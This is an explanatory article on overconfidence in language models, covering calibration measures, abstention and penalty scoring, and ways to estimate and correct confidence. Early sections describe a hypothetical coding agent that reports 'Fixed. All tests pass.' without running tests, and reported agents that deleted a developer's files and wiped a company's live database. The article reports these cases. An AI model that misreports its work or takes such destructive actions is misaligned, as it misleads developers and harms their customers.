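# Reducing overconfidence in AI outputs: calibrated confidence, abstention and deferral

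## What overconfident outputs are and how they are measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. An output is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than the system's accuracy justifies. Some remedies lower the expressed certainty until it matches how often the system is right. Others let the system decline to answer (abstention) or pass the case to a person or another model (deferral).

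A plausible falsehood that a model states confidently is usually called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Someone who asked only once would see a single date in the requested format, with no sign that a second attempt would give a different one, and could copy the error into a biography or form with no reason to check it. Newer models have the same fault. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in November 2025 what the letters PGGB stand for, and each gave a different wrong expansion.

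Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by editing files and running programs, can make the same kind of mistake about their own work. In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. The agent changes the code, never runs the tests, and reports, "Fixed. All tests pass." The developer releases the change. When customers complain that they are still being charged twice, she looks for the cause everywhere except in the code she believes is fixed. An honest report of failure would have set her back an afternoon, but this false success also leaves her with refunds to pay and a misdirected search.

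A mistake alone does not make an output overconfident. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a coding agent that deleted about 48,000 of a developer's live files and then wrote to him, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." (The story rests on one Reddit post, since deleted.) The damage was large, but the agent reported it accurately. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* covers an agent that wiped the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, and customers lost reservations. There too, the harm came from the agent's actions, not from a false claim about them. Overconfidence shows only over many answers. A single confident wrong answer does not prove it, because a system that states 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten.

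Deliberate deception is different because it requires a system to have information that its claim is false and to make the claim in order to mislead. If the agent in the invented case had run the tests, recorded three failures and still written "All tests pass", the claim might have been deceptive. An agent that never ran the tests has no such information to hide. The measures below compare what a system states with what turns out to be true, so both agents would get the same bad score.

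### Calibration and discrimination

Measuring overconfidence requires expressing confidence as a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely an answer or action is to be right. A model can state this number in its answer (verbalized confidence), or a separate component can compute it.

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster to show that this requirement can be lenient or strict. The lenient version requires only that the forecaster's average prediction match the share of rainy days. The strict version requires a match at every forecast level, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Overconfidence is miscalibration in which confidence exceeds the share of right answers.

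The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, sort the answers by confidence into ten bins. In each bin they take the distance between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and then they average those distances, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

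Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. ECE uses the absolute value of the difference, so either underconfidence or overconfidence can make it high.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence in each answer, and gets 70 right. All the answers fall in one bin, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

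The Brier score, a second measure, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Each right answer in the example contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. If the system states 70% every time instead, the gap is 0 and the Brier score drops to (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21. No other constant confidence gives a lower score, because when a share $p$ of the answers is right and the system always states $q$, the score is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, which is smallest at $q = p$. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

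The system that always states 70% is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which 30 answers are wrong, because all 100 carry the same number. It lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting one half. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1. Constant confidence makes every pair a tie, so it gives 0.5, the same as chance.

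A system can have both properties, only one, or neither. The table extends the example to four ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers, 70 of which are right. In the last two rows, the system sorts the answers into two groups of 50, one with 45 right and the other with 25.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
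| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the better half, 85% on the worse | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| 90% on the better half, 50% on the worse | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Replacing 95% with 90% and 85% with 50% turns the third row into the fourth. Simple relabelling like this can repair calibration afterwards, given some answers with known outcomes to fit it on. It doesn't help a system that states 90% for every answer, because the stated confidence is the same throughout; that system needs new information about the answers. Both relabelling and new information can improve the Brier score, which is why Terven and colleagues caution that a better Brier score does not by itself demonstrate better calibration.

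Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or correctness-only reinforcement learning, and several papers have found that it worsens calibration. The model had to combine facts from several paragraphs to answer each question, and for many questions the researchers had removed a paragraph it needed. The trained model got 63% right. Its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would have got by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

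Damani and colleagues also tested other confidence measures on that model's answers. A linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.55. The average probability that the model had assigned to the words of its answer had an ECE of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.72. The average probability is much better for deciding which answers to distrust, even though the probe has the better ECE. The probe's good ECE reflects little information about individual answers. Its Brier score was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 that would have come from assigning 63% confidence to every answer.

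None of these measures is an error rate. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases in their 2026 article to prevent this confusion. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if it is always right.

### Coverage and selective risk

The simplest way to use confidence is to set a threshold, so that the system shows answers with confidence above it and withholds the rest. Coverage measures the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk measures the share of those answers that are wrong.

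In the last row of the table, a threshold of 80% leaves 50 answers, five of them wrong, which reduces coverage from 1 to 0.50 and selective risk from 0.30 to 0.10. When every answer has a confidence of 70%, any threshold shows all the answers or none. The third row ranks answers as well as the fourth, but all its confidence values are above 80%, so the same threshold shows every answer. A threshold is useful only if the confidence values discriminate between right and wrong answers, and they must also be calibrated for an 80% threshold to select answers that are at least 80% likely to be right.

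Coverage and selective risk should be reported together, because a system can always make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. A system that never answers makes no errors, and its selective risk is undefined. The 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues gives two examples from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to 2.6%. The later GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to 63.2%. Selective risk was therefore about 79% at 97% coverage for o4-mini and about 57% at 37% coverage for GPT-5-mini.

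Neither GPT-5-mini nor o4-mini is reliable on obscure facts, but GPT-5-mini gives users wrong answers far less often. o4-mini still has higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, because GPT-5-mini lost points by abstaining. When the researchers instructed both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so a lack of facts does not explain GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy.

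### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues think that this way of scoring explains much of the problem. The first part of their account concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word over a huge body of text. They prove that pretraining leads to some errors even when the text contains none. Producing a valid statement is in a sense harder than judging whether a given statement is valid, and by their theorem the model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging them. Spelling mistakes are rare because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

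That accounts for errors, but not for why a model that has gone through further training still produces a date when it could say "I don't know". Grading explains this. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of $p$ and abstaining has a score of 0, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a random birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, is worth guessing under this rule. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher on every such test than a model with identical knowledge that abstains when it is unsure.

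Students also guess when unsure on exams that don't penalize wrong answers. But students are corrected outside school too, while language models are mostly evaluated on exam-like tests. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, and its instructions may rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains factual errors. Developers choose training data, architectures and algorithms partly by such scores, so the incentive to guess affects a model even if nobody trains it on the benchmarks.

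Their alternative keeps 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and subtracts $t/(1-t)$ for an error, where $t$ is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. Take $t = 0.75$, so that an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, a slip; its own formula and the 2026 article both give 3.) For a model that is 60% likely to be right, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Abstaining is worth 0, and it should abstain. At $t = 0.5$ an error costs only 1 point, answering is worth 0.2, and the same model with the same knowledge should answer. Setting $t = 0$ brings back ordinary grading. Terven and colleagues use the same rule on a different scale, where a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$, and the expected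 value of answering is simply $p - t$.

Scoring the two OpenAI models after the fact at $t = 0.5$ reverses their order. GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2, both below the zero they would have scored by abstaining on every question.

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including several Indian entrance exams and, in the past, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want AI testers to change how they apply such penalties in two ways. First, they want the prompt to state the confidence threshold for answering. They argue that without it, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains would each score best under some penalty, and developers would never agree on which penalty is fair. Second, they want mainstream benchmarks to adopt the rule, because they think a few specialized hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the other benchmarks.

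In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of stating a confidence threshold in the prompt. They gave SimpleQA questions to four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still far too little. At 0.75 and 0.9, all four had average scores below zero, which is what a model would score by always answering "I don't know".

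The same experiment shows that a developer who looks only at accuracy could reject a remedy that helps under another scoring rule. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Without a stated scoring rule, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 and also lowered the other three models' accuracy. With a threshold of 0.5 in the prompt and the matching penalty, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

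The rule has limits, some of which its proposers concede. Users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. The rule also applies the same penalty to every error, though inventing an acronym does less harm than overstating an elevator's capacity. More fundamentally, an incentive to abstain when the chance of being correct is below 75% does not help a model that cannot estimate whether that chance is 60% or 95%. Terven and colleagues make this point about their own version of the rule.

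The penalty rule rewards well-judged abstention, and it can also be used to reward accurate confidence. A model that states confidence $c$ in effect answers at every threshold below $c$ and abstains at every threshold above it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that adding up the rule's payoffs over all thresholds, with positive weights, gives a proper scoring rule. For example, the weight $2(1-t)$ gives a total of $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is the usual one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score.

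### Where a defence can act

If the agent's repair in the double-charge example has a 60% chance of being sound, things can go wrong at five points. First, the estimate may be 0.99 instead of 0.6. Second, even if the estimate is right, the report may still read "Fixed. All tests pass." Third, the agent may claim success when it should make no claim. With a threshold of 0.75, it should not claim this repair succeeded, however carefully it words the claim. Fourth, if the agent makes no claim, somebody still has to deal with the fault, and the handover determines whether the case goes to a colleague, a stronger model or nobody. Fifth, a developer who reads "60% likely to be fixed" can run the tests herself, but she may release the change anyway.

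## Estimating how likely an answer is to be right

A program can estimate the probability that an answer is right, such as the 60% chance that the coding agent's repair is sound, in several ways. It can use the probabilities of the words in the answer, ask the model whether its answer is true, measure the agreement among several answers to the same question, or examine the model's internal activations. These methods differ in how much computation they need and which errors they miss. Most of them also produce numbers that developers have to correct before using them as probabilities.

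### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so using them as a measure of confidence takes almost no extra computation. However, the developer needs access to them, which some commercial services don't provide.

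The simplest version multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. The product falls with every token. At 0.9 per token, a three-token answer gets 0.73 and a ten-token answer 0.35, though the longer answer may be just as reliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, average the logarithms instead:

$$s(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

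Here $x$ is the question, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to token $y_t$ given the question and the earlier tokens in the answer.

Averaging adjusts for length, but the probability is still that of one particular wording. A model that names Einstein in every attempt may split its probability among "Einstein", "Albert Einstein" and "It was Einstein", so that none of them scores high. Averaging can also make a wrong answer seem more likely to be right than it is. Once a model has written "Syd" as the capital of Australia, the rest of "Sydney" is almost certain, which raises the average.

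Reasoning before the answer causes a larger distortion. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 1912 in 60% of its attempts at a question and to 1915 in the other 40%. Once the model has written "so the year must be 1912", it will give 1912 as its answer with a probability of perhaps 0.99. That number mostly measures whether the model copies its own conclusion correctly. The uncertainty was in the reasoning, and over all attempts the probability of 1912 is about 0.6. Zhang and colleagues leave the reasoning tokens out of their average, but the inflation remains because the answer's probabilities still depend on the reasoning before it. Damani and colleagues' results for their model trained only for correctness fit this account. The model was right 63% of the time, and its average word probability had an ECE of 0.36, which is about what an average confidence of 0.99 would give.

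When the possible answers form a short list, a developer can improve the estimate by comparing them. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the raw probability $c$ of the chosen answer by the total for all the permitted answers $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$\hat{c}(y \mid x) = \frac{c(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} c(y' \mid x)}$$

Suppose a model has to label news articles as "sport" or "business". For one article it gives "sport" 0.30 and "business" 0.05, and the rest goes to irrelevant tokens such as "The". For another it gives "sport" 0.50 and "business" 0.40. The second "sport" label has the higher raw probability, but normalizing over the two labels gives 0.86 for the first article and 0.56 for the second. The order reverses because normalizing takes the competing label's probability into account.

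Xie and colleagues compared raw and normalized confidence for five open models on seven benchmarks. Normalization raised AUROC in 29 of the 35 model-benchmark combinations, lowered it in five (by at most 0.018) and left it unchanged in one. The gain varied by model, with average AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but only from 0.791 to 0.792 for GLM-4 9B.

### The model's own True/False judgement

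Most questions have no short list of permitted answers, but a developer can create one by asking the model about the answer it has just given. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method, known as P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). A second prompt contains the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The program then reads the logits of "True" and "False" for the next token and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Softmax makes each probability proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$, so the common denominator cancels:

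$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{True}}}}{e^{z_{\text{True}}} + e^{z_{\text{False}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{True}} - z_{\text{False}})}} = \text{sigmoid}(z_{\text{True}} - z_{\text{False}})$$

If the two logits are equal, $p$ is 0.5. If the logit for "True" is 2 higher than the logit for "False", $p$ is 0.88, and if it is 2 lower, $p$ is 0.12. The formula is exact when each word is a single token.

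The model has to read one more prompt but doesn't have to write anything, because the program needs only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. The method also avoids the problem of wording, since "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein" can both get a high probability of "True".

Xie and colleagues use the same formula with "Yes" and "No". On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, their five models had AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.86, so the judgements separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Calibration was poor, with an ECE between 0.18 and 0.41, largely because the confidence scores cluster near 0 and 1. The researchers had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, look up documents whenever its confidence in a TriviaQA answer fell below a threshold. It did so for 25% of the questions with the threshold at 0.1 and for 31% with the threshold at 0.9. Only about one answer in eighteen had a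 confidence between those two values, so a developer could not have made the model look up documents for half of the questions with any threshold in this range.

They blame reinforcement learning, the last training stage of most current models. If answers of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, and training rewards the model for the correct verdict, then saying "Yes" with probability $q$ gives an average reward of $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$. That is highest at $q = 1$, so the reward pushes the model towards certainty. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, a model learns to reproduce given texts, so if 70% of them contain "Yes", the best probability for "Yes" is 0.7.

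To test this, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B further on the seven benchmarks and the matching self-evaluation questions. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The case against reinforcement learning is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning, and a further round with the GRPO algorithm barely changed the AUROC (0.809) and lowered the ECE slightly, to 0.135. Only training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) reduced the AUROC, to 0.785. The supervised model was also tested on the same seven benchmarks that supplied its training questions, so its results don't show how well it would do on other material.

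A more basic weakness of P(True) is that the same model both generates and evaluates the answer. If it has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably give that answer and then rate it as true.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A program can also ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers match. Kalai and colleagues used a minimal version of this, having models abstain if two answers disagreed. Disagreement can be a clear sign that an answer is unreliable, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for one person.

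To count matches, the program has to decide which answers mean the same thing, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as one answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed semantic entropy for this purpose. In the implementation by Zhang and colleagues, the model writes ten additional answers with some randomness in its choice of words. Two answers go into the same group only if each implies the other as an answer to the question. With $p_c$ for the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

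$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Lower entropy means higher confidence. The entropy is 0 when all ten answers are in one group and reaches its maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when each answer is in its own group. A split of 7, 2 and 1 gives 0.80.

The entropy describes the question, not the particular answer a user sees. Ten samples split evenly between two dates have an entropy of 0.69, which is lower than the 0.80 for a split of 7, 2 and 1, even though the leading answer in the second case has 70% of the samples. For judging a single answer, the share of samples that agree with it is a more direct measure, and it already lies between 0 and 1.

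Zhang and colleagues compared the estimators on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They withheld the same share of answers under each estimator, starting with the least confident, and checked how many were wrong. With average log-probability as the score, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy. All three models reasoned before answering, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Each new sample includes new reasoning, so agreement between samples reflects uncertainty that token probabilities no longer show once the model has reached a conclusion.

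This requires generating ten more answers per question and comparing them. For a model that reasons at length, each question then takes roughly eleven times as much compute.

Sampling misses errors that the model makes consistently. A model may make up a different birthday on each attempt because nothing in its training text favours one date, but it will repeat a widespread misconception that the text does favour. If it answers "Sydney" 97% of the time when asked for the capital of Australia, ten samples will all agree in about three cases out of four. The entropy of those samples will then be 0, just as it would be for a fact that the model has learned well. Taking a hundred samples would measure the 97% more precisely but wouldn't show that the answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse by concentrating a model's probability on fewer answers, which is why Xie and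 colleagues consider sampling an especially poor fit for models trained that way.

### Confidence heads

A confidence head learns from a record of the model's right and wrong answers. Kadavath and colleagues also trained such a predictor in their 2022 paper. Besides using P(True), they trained models to predict from the question alone whether they could answer it, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know".

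To build a head, developers first have the model answer some thousands of questions with known answers. A judge, usually another language model, labels each answer right ($y_i = 1$) or wrong ($y_i = 0$). For each answer the developers also save a vector of activations $h_i$, typically a few thousand numbers from one layer of the network at one token. Zhang and colleagues take the last layer at the last token of the response. The language model itself stays unchanged. The head is a set of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that turn the activations into a probability:

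$$p_i = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

A wrong answer adds 4.6 to the summed loss if the head gave it a 0.99 probability of being right, and 0.9 if the head gave it 0.6. Cross-entropy, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so the head minimizes its average loss by matching the actual frequency of right answers. For example, if answers with similar activations are right 70% of the time, the average loss is 0.61 when the head outputs 0.7 and 0.93 when it outputs 0.95.

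Zhang and colleagues had up to 10,000 labelled questions per dataset and set aside a fifth of them to choose the strength of the penalty. Once fitted, the head adds almost no computation per answer. It was the most consistent of their four estimators, although semantic entropy did better for one model on two of the three datasets. Using this method requires labelled answers and access to the model's activations, and developers have to refit the head whenever they train the model further.

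*Local or Escalate?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a head where there is no time for sampling. MiniCPM-o 4.5 is a small speech model that listens and talks at the same time. When it switches from listening to speaking, the researchers' program either lets it answer or passes the question to a stronger model. A logistic head reads activations from layer 22 of the model's 36 and estimates the probability that the model's answer will be wrong. The researchers fitted the head on 5,228 questions, with GPT-5.4 mini judging the answers. On a fast graphics processor, the head's inputs are typically ready within 45 milliseconds for spoken questions, while a call to GPT-5.4 mini for a second opinion took about 0.7 seconds.

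On four outside collections of spoken English questions, the head had an average AUROC of 0.775. The next-token distribution, read at the same moment, reached 0.545, which is close to chance. The comparison favors the head, because at that point the model has produced at most the first words of its answer, and the next token may be a filler such as "Well". The result shows that the probability of an opening word barely predicts failure, but the comparison doesn't test the probability of a complete answer.

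He and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the words of the same 5,228 questions. Its AUROC fell from 0.76 on questions of the kind it had trained on to 0.53 on the outside collections, while the head's fell only from 0.85 to 0.78. GPT-5.4 mini reached 0.72 when it read a transcript and estimated whether a small model would get the question wrong. The activations therefore carry some information about this model's failures that neither the classifier nor GPT-5.4 mini found in the wording. More complicated replacements for the head, a small neural network and a set of decision trees, both did worse on the outside collections.

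The choice of layer can matter a great deal. He and colleagues trained heads on typed questions about other subjects and tested them on mathematics. The AUROC was 0.931 at layer 22 but 0.366 at the final layer, where the head tended to rate wrong answers as safer than right ones. With spoken questions, the final layer's AUROC was 0.936. The researchers suspect that training for turn-taking took over the late layers for typed input, but they haven't established why spoken input was unaffected.

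The speech head had an AUROC of 0.81 on specific but wrong answers, which made up about 70% of the model's failures, but it did no better than chance (0.47) on slips in multi-step reasoning. This makes sense because the head makes its prediction at the start of an answer, before the model has made the slip. Waiting for two more chunks of the answer raised the average AUROC on the outside collections from 0.755 to 0.791, but also delayed the handover.

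In other cases, the estimates ranked answers well but were too high or too low overall. On the school mathematics questions in their own test set, He and colleagues found five wrong answers that the stronger model could have corrected. The head ranked them as riskier than most of the right answers, but its highest estimate for them was 0.50, below the threshold of 0.55, so the speech model kept all five questions. Heads can lose calibration in this way on material that differs from their training data. Damani and colleagues also found this for the classifiers and probes in their comparison.

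### Correcting the numbers afterwards

A developer can recalibrate scores that run too high or too low by fitting a function on answers with known outcomes and applying it to the score of every later answer.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single adjustable number, the temperature $\tau$, before the softmax. Values of $\tau$ above 1 pull the probabilities closer together. With two options, temperature scaling divides the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $\tau$. In the invented example below, a temperature of 2 corrects an overconfident model.

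| Stated confidence | Share right | Log-odds | Log-odds ÷ 2 | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91% | 4.60 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 2.94 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| 0.70 | 60% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

With two options, temperature scaling leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged because its log-odds are 0. It therefore can't fully correct a model that is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 and 20% of the time when its confidence is 0.5. Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, can do so because it also adds a constant. It computes $\text{sigmoid}(a s + b)$, where $s$ is the old log-odds and the developer fits $a$ and $b$ by minimizing cross-entropy. With $a = 0.82$ and $b = -1.39$, 0.9 becomes 0.60 and 0.5 becomes 0.20.

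Neither method can improve how a single score ranks answers. Dividing every score by 2, or multiplying every score by a positive number and adding a constant, keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. If a wrong answer has a score of 0.95 and a right one has 0.70, recalibration can change both numbers, but the wrong answer will still have the higher score.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, applied temperature scaling to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on questions with four options. The best temperature was 4.1, which would turn a probability of 0.99 into 0.75 if there were only two options. After scaling, the ECE was 0.046 and the AUROC was 0.90. With four options, temperature scaling can change the AUROC slightly, because the temperature alters how much the weaker options count in the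 softmax. The paper describes AUROC as unaffected. Suppose the top option's logit is 2 above one option's and 10 above the other two on one question, and 3.2 above all three on another. The top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.89. At a temperature of 4 they become 0.56 and 0.43, so the first question now has the higher top probability.

Good calibration doesn't stop a system from being confidently wrong. In Khan and K S (2026), in *PolyRoute*, the best classifier sorted 322 customer messages into three departments with an ECE of 0.011. It made 11 errors, six of them at a confidence of 0.9 or higher. With an average confidence of 97.7%, at least three quarters of all its decisions must have been in that range, so six errors are no more than one would expect from a calibrated system. (A language model wrote all the messages, and real ones may be harder to sort.)

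### Whether models use confidence when they abstain

All these methods let an outside program estimate confidence. Kumaran and colleagues investigated whether a model's own choice to answer or abstain depends on anything similar. They ran a four-phase study with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They turned SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and told the models to reply with a single number, without reasoning.

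In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the temperature-scaled probability of the chosen option as a measure of confidence from before abstention was possible. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten verbal ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The second phase repeated the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%, and less often where its earlier confidence had been high. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, and around that point each additional 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by roughly 12 percentage points. Confidence had about ten times as much effect as the question's difficulty, its subject matter or the availability of relevant text on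 Wikipedia. The 77% figure partly reflects warnings in the instructions that some questions might have no correct option (all of them had one) and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

GPT-4o did not make good use of this information. It answered 43.4% of the questions and got 69.1% of those right, only slightly better than its accuracy when it had to answer every question. If the AUROC of 0.90 held for these questions too, at least 81% of the answers in the most confident 43% of its first-phase answers must have been right. Applying a threshold to the probabilities would therefore have selected questions to answer better than GPT-4o did.

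To test whether confidence affects abstention causally, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B directly in the third phase of their study. They took 25 questions on which the model had clearly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, all of them answered correctly. The difference between the average activations of the two groups gave them a direction for "more confident". They then added or subtracted a small multiple of it while the model answered or abstained on 500 other questions. Without intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest intervention towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. In a statistical breakdown, 67.1% of the effect came from a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26.2% from a change in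 how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

This shows that an internal quantity controls abstention, but it is less clear that this quantity estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Kumaran and colleagues built the direction from the gap between the best answer and the abstention option, so adding it should favour answering almost by definition. The probability shift in their breakdown is also a change in the probabilities that determine which option Gemma picks. Accuracy on the answered questions also changed little, from 59.2% when Gemma answered a third of them to 53.7% when it answered 93%. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time, so Gemma had been abstaining on many questions that it could get right.

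In the fourth phase, the prompt stated a threshold, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, and told the models to abstain if their confidence was below it. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, and a model's first-phase confidence on a question still helped to predict whether it would abstain. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction and kept the one that worked best. GPT-4o was far too cautious. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time when the threshold was only about 46%. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained too little, though those tests used open questions and explicit penalties.

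The verbal ratings were worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models they helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that both measures capture only part of a richer internal state. In support of this, linear probes on Gemma's activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in the probability-based confidence and 39% of the variation in the verbal ratings, and each measure added almost nothing to what the activations already explained about the other. However, the activations were no better than the token probabilities at predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.62. The speech head's large advantage over token probabilities therefore doesn't carry over to every setting. When the whole answer is a single token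 from a list of four, the probability of that token may already contain most of the information a head could use.

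## Training a model to state calibrated probabilities

Developers can also train a model to state calibrated probabilities, so that they don't need correcting afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards right answers and ignores confidence, so it makes models more accurate but leaves them overconfident, sometimes more than before.

### What correctness-only training does to confidence

Damani and colleagues experimented with Qwen2.5-7B using multi-paragraph questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Training the model only for correctness raised its accuracy on these questions from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% before training, 53.9% after), but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

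Training raised the model's confidence on both HotpotQA and the other datasets. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the untrained model's average confidence was at most about 0.93 on either group. After training, its scores matched a constant 100%. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose more than confidence, which narrowed the gap. On the other datasets, only confidence rose.

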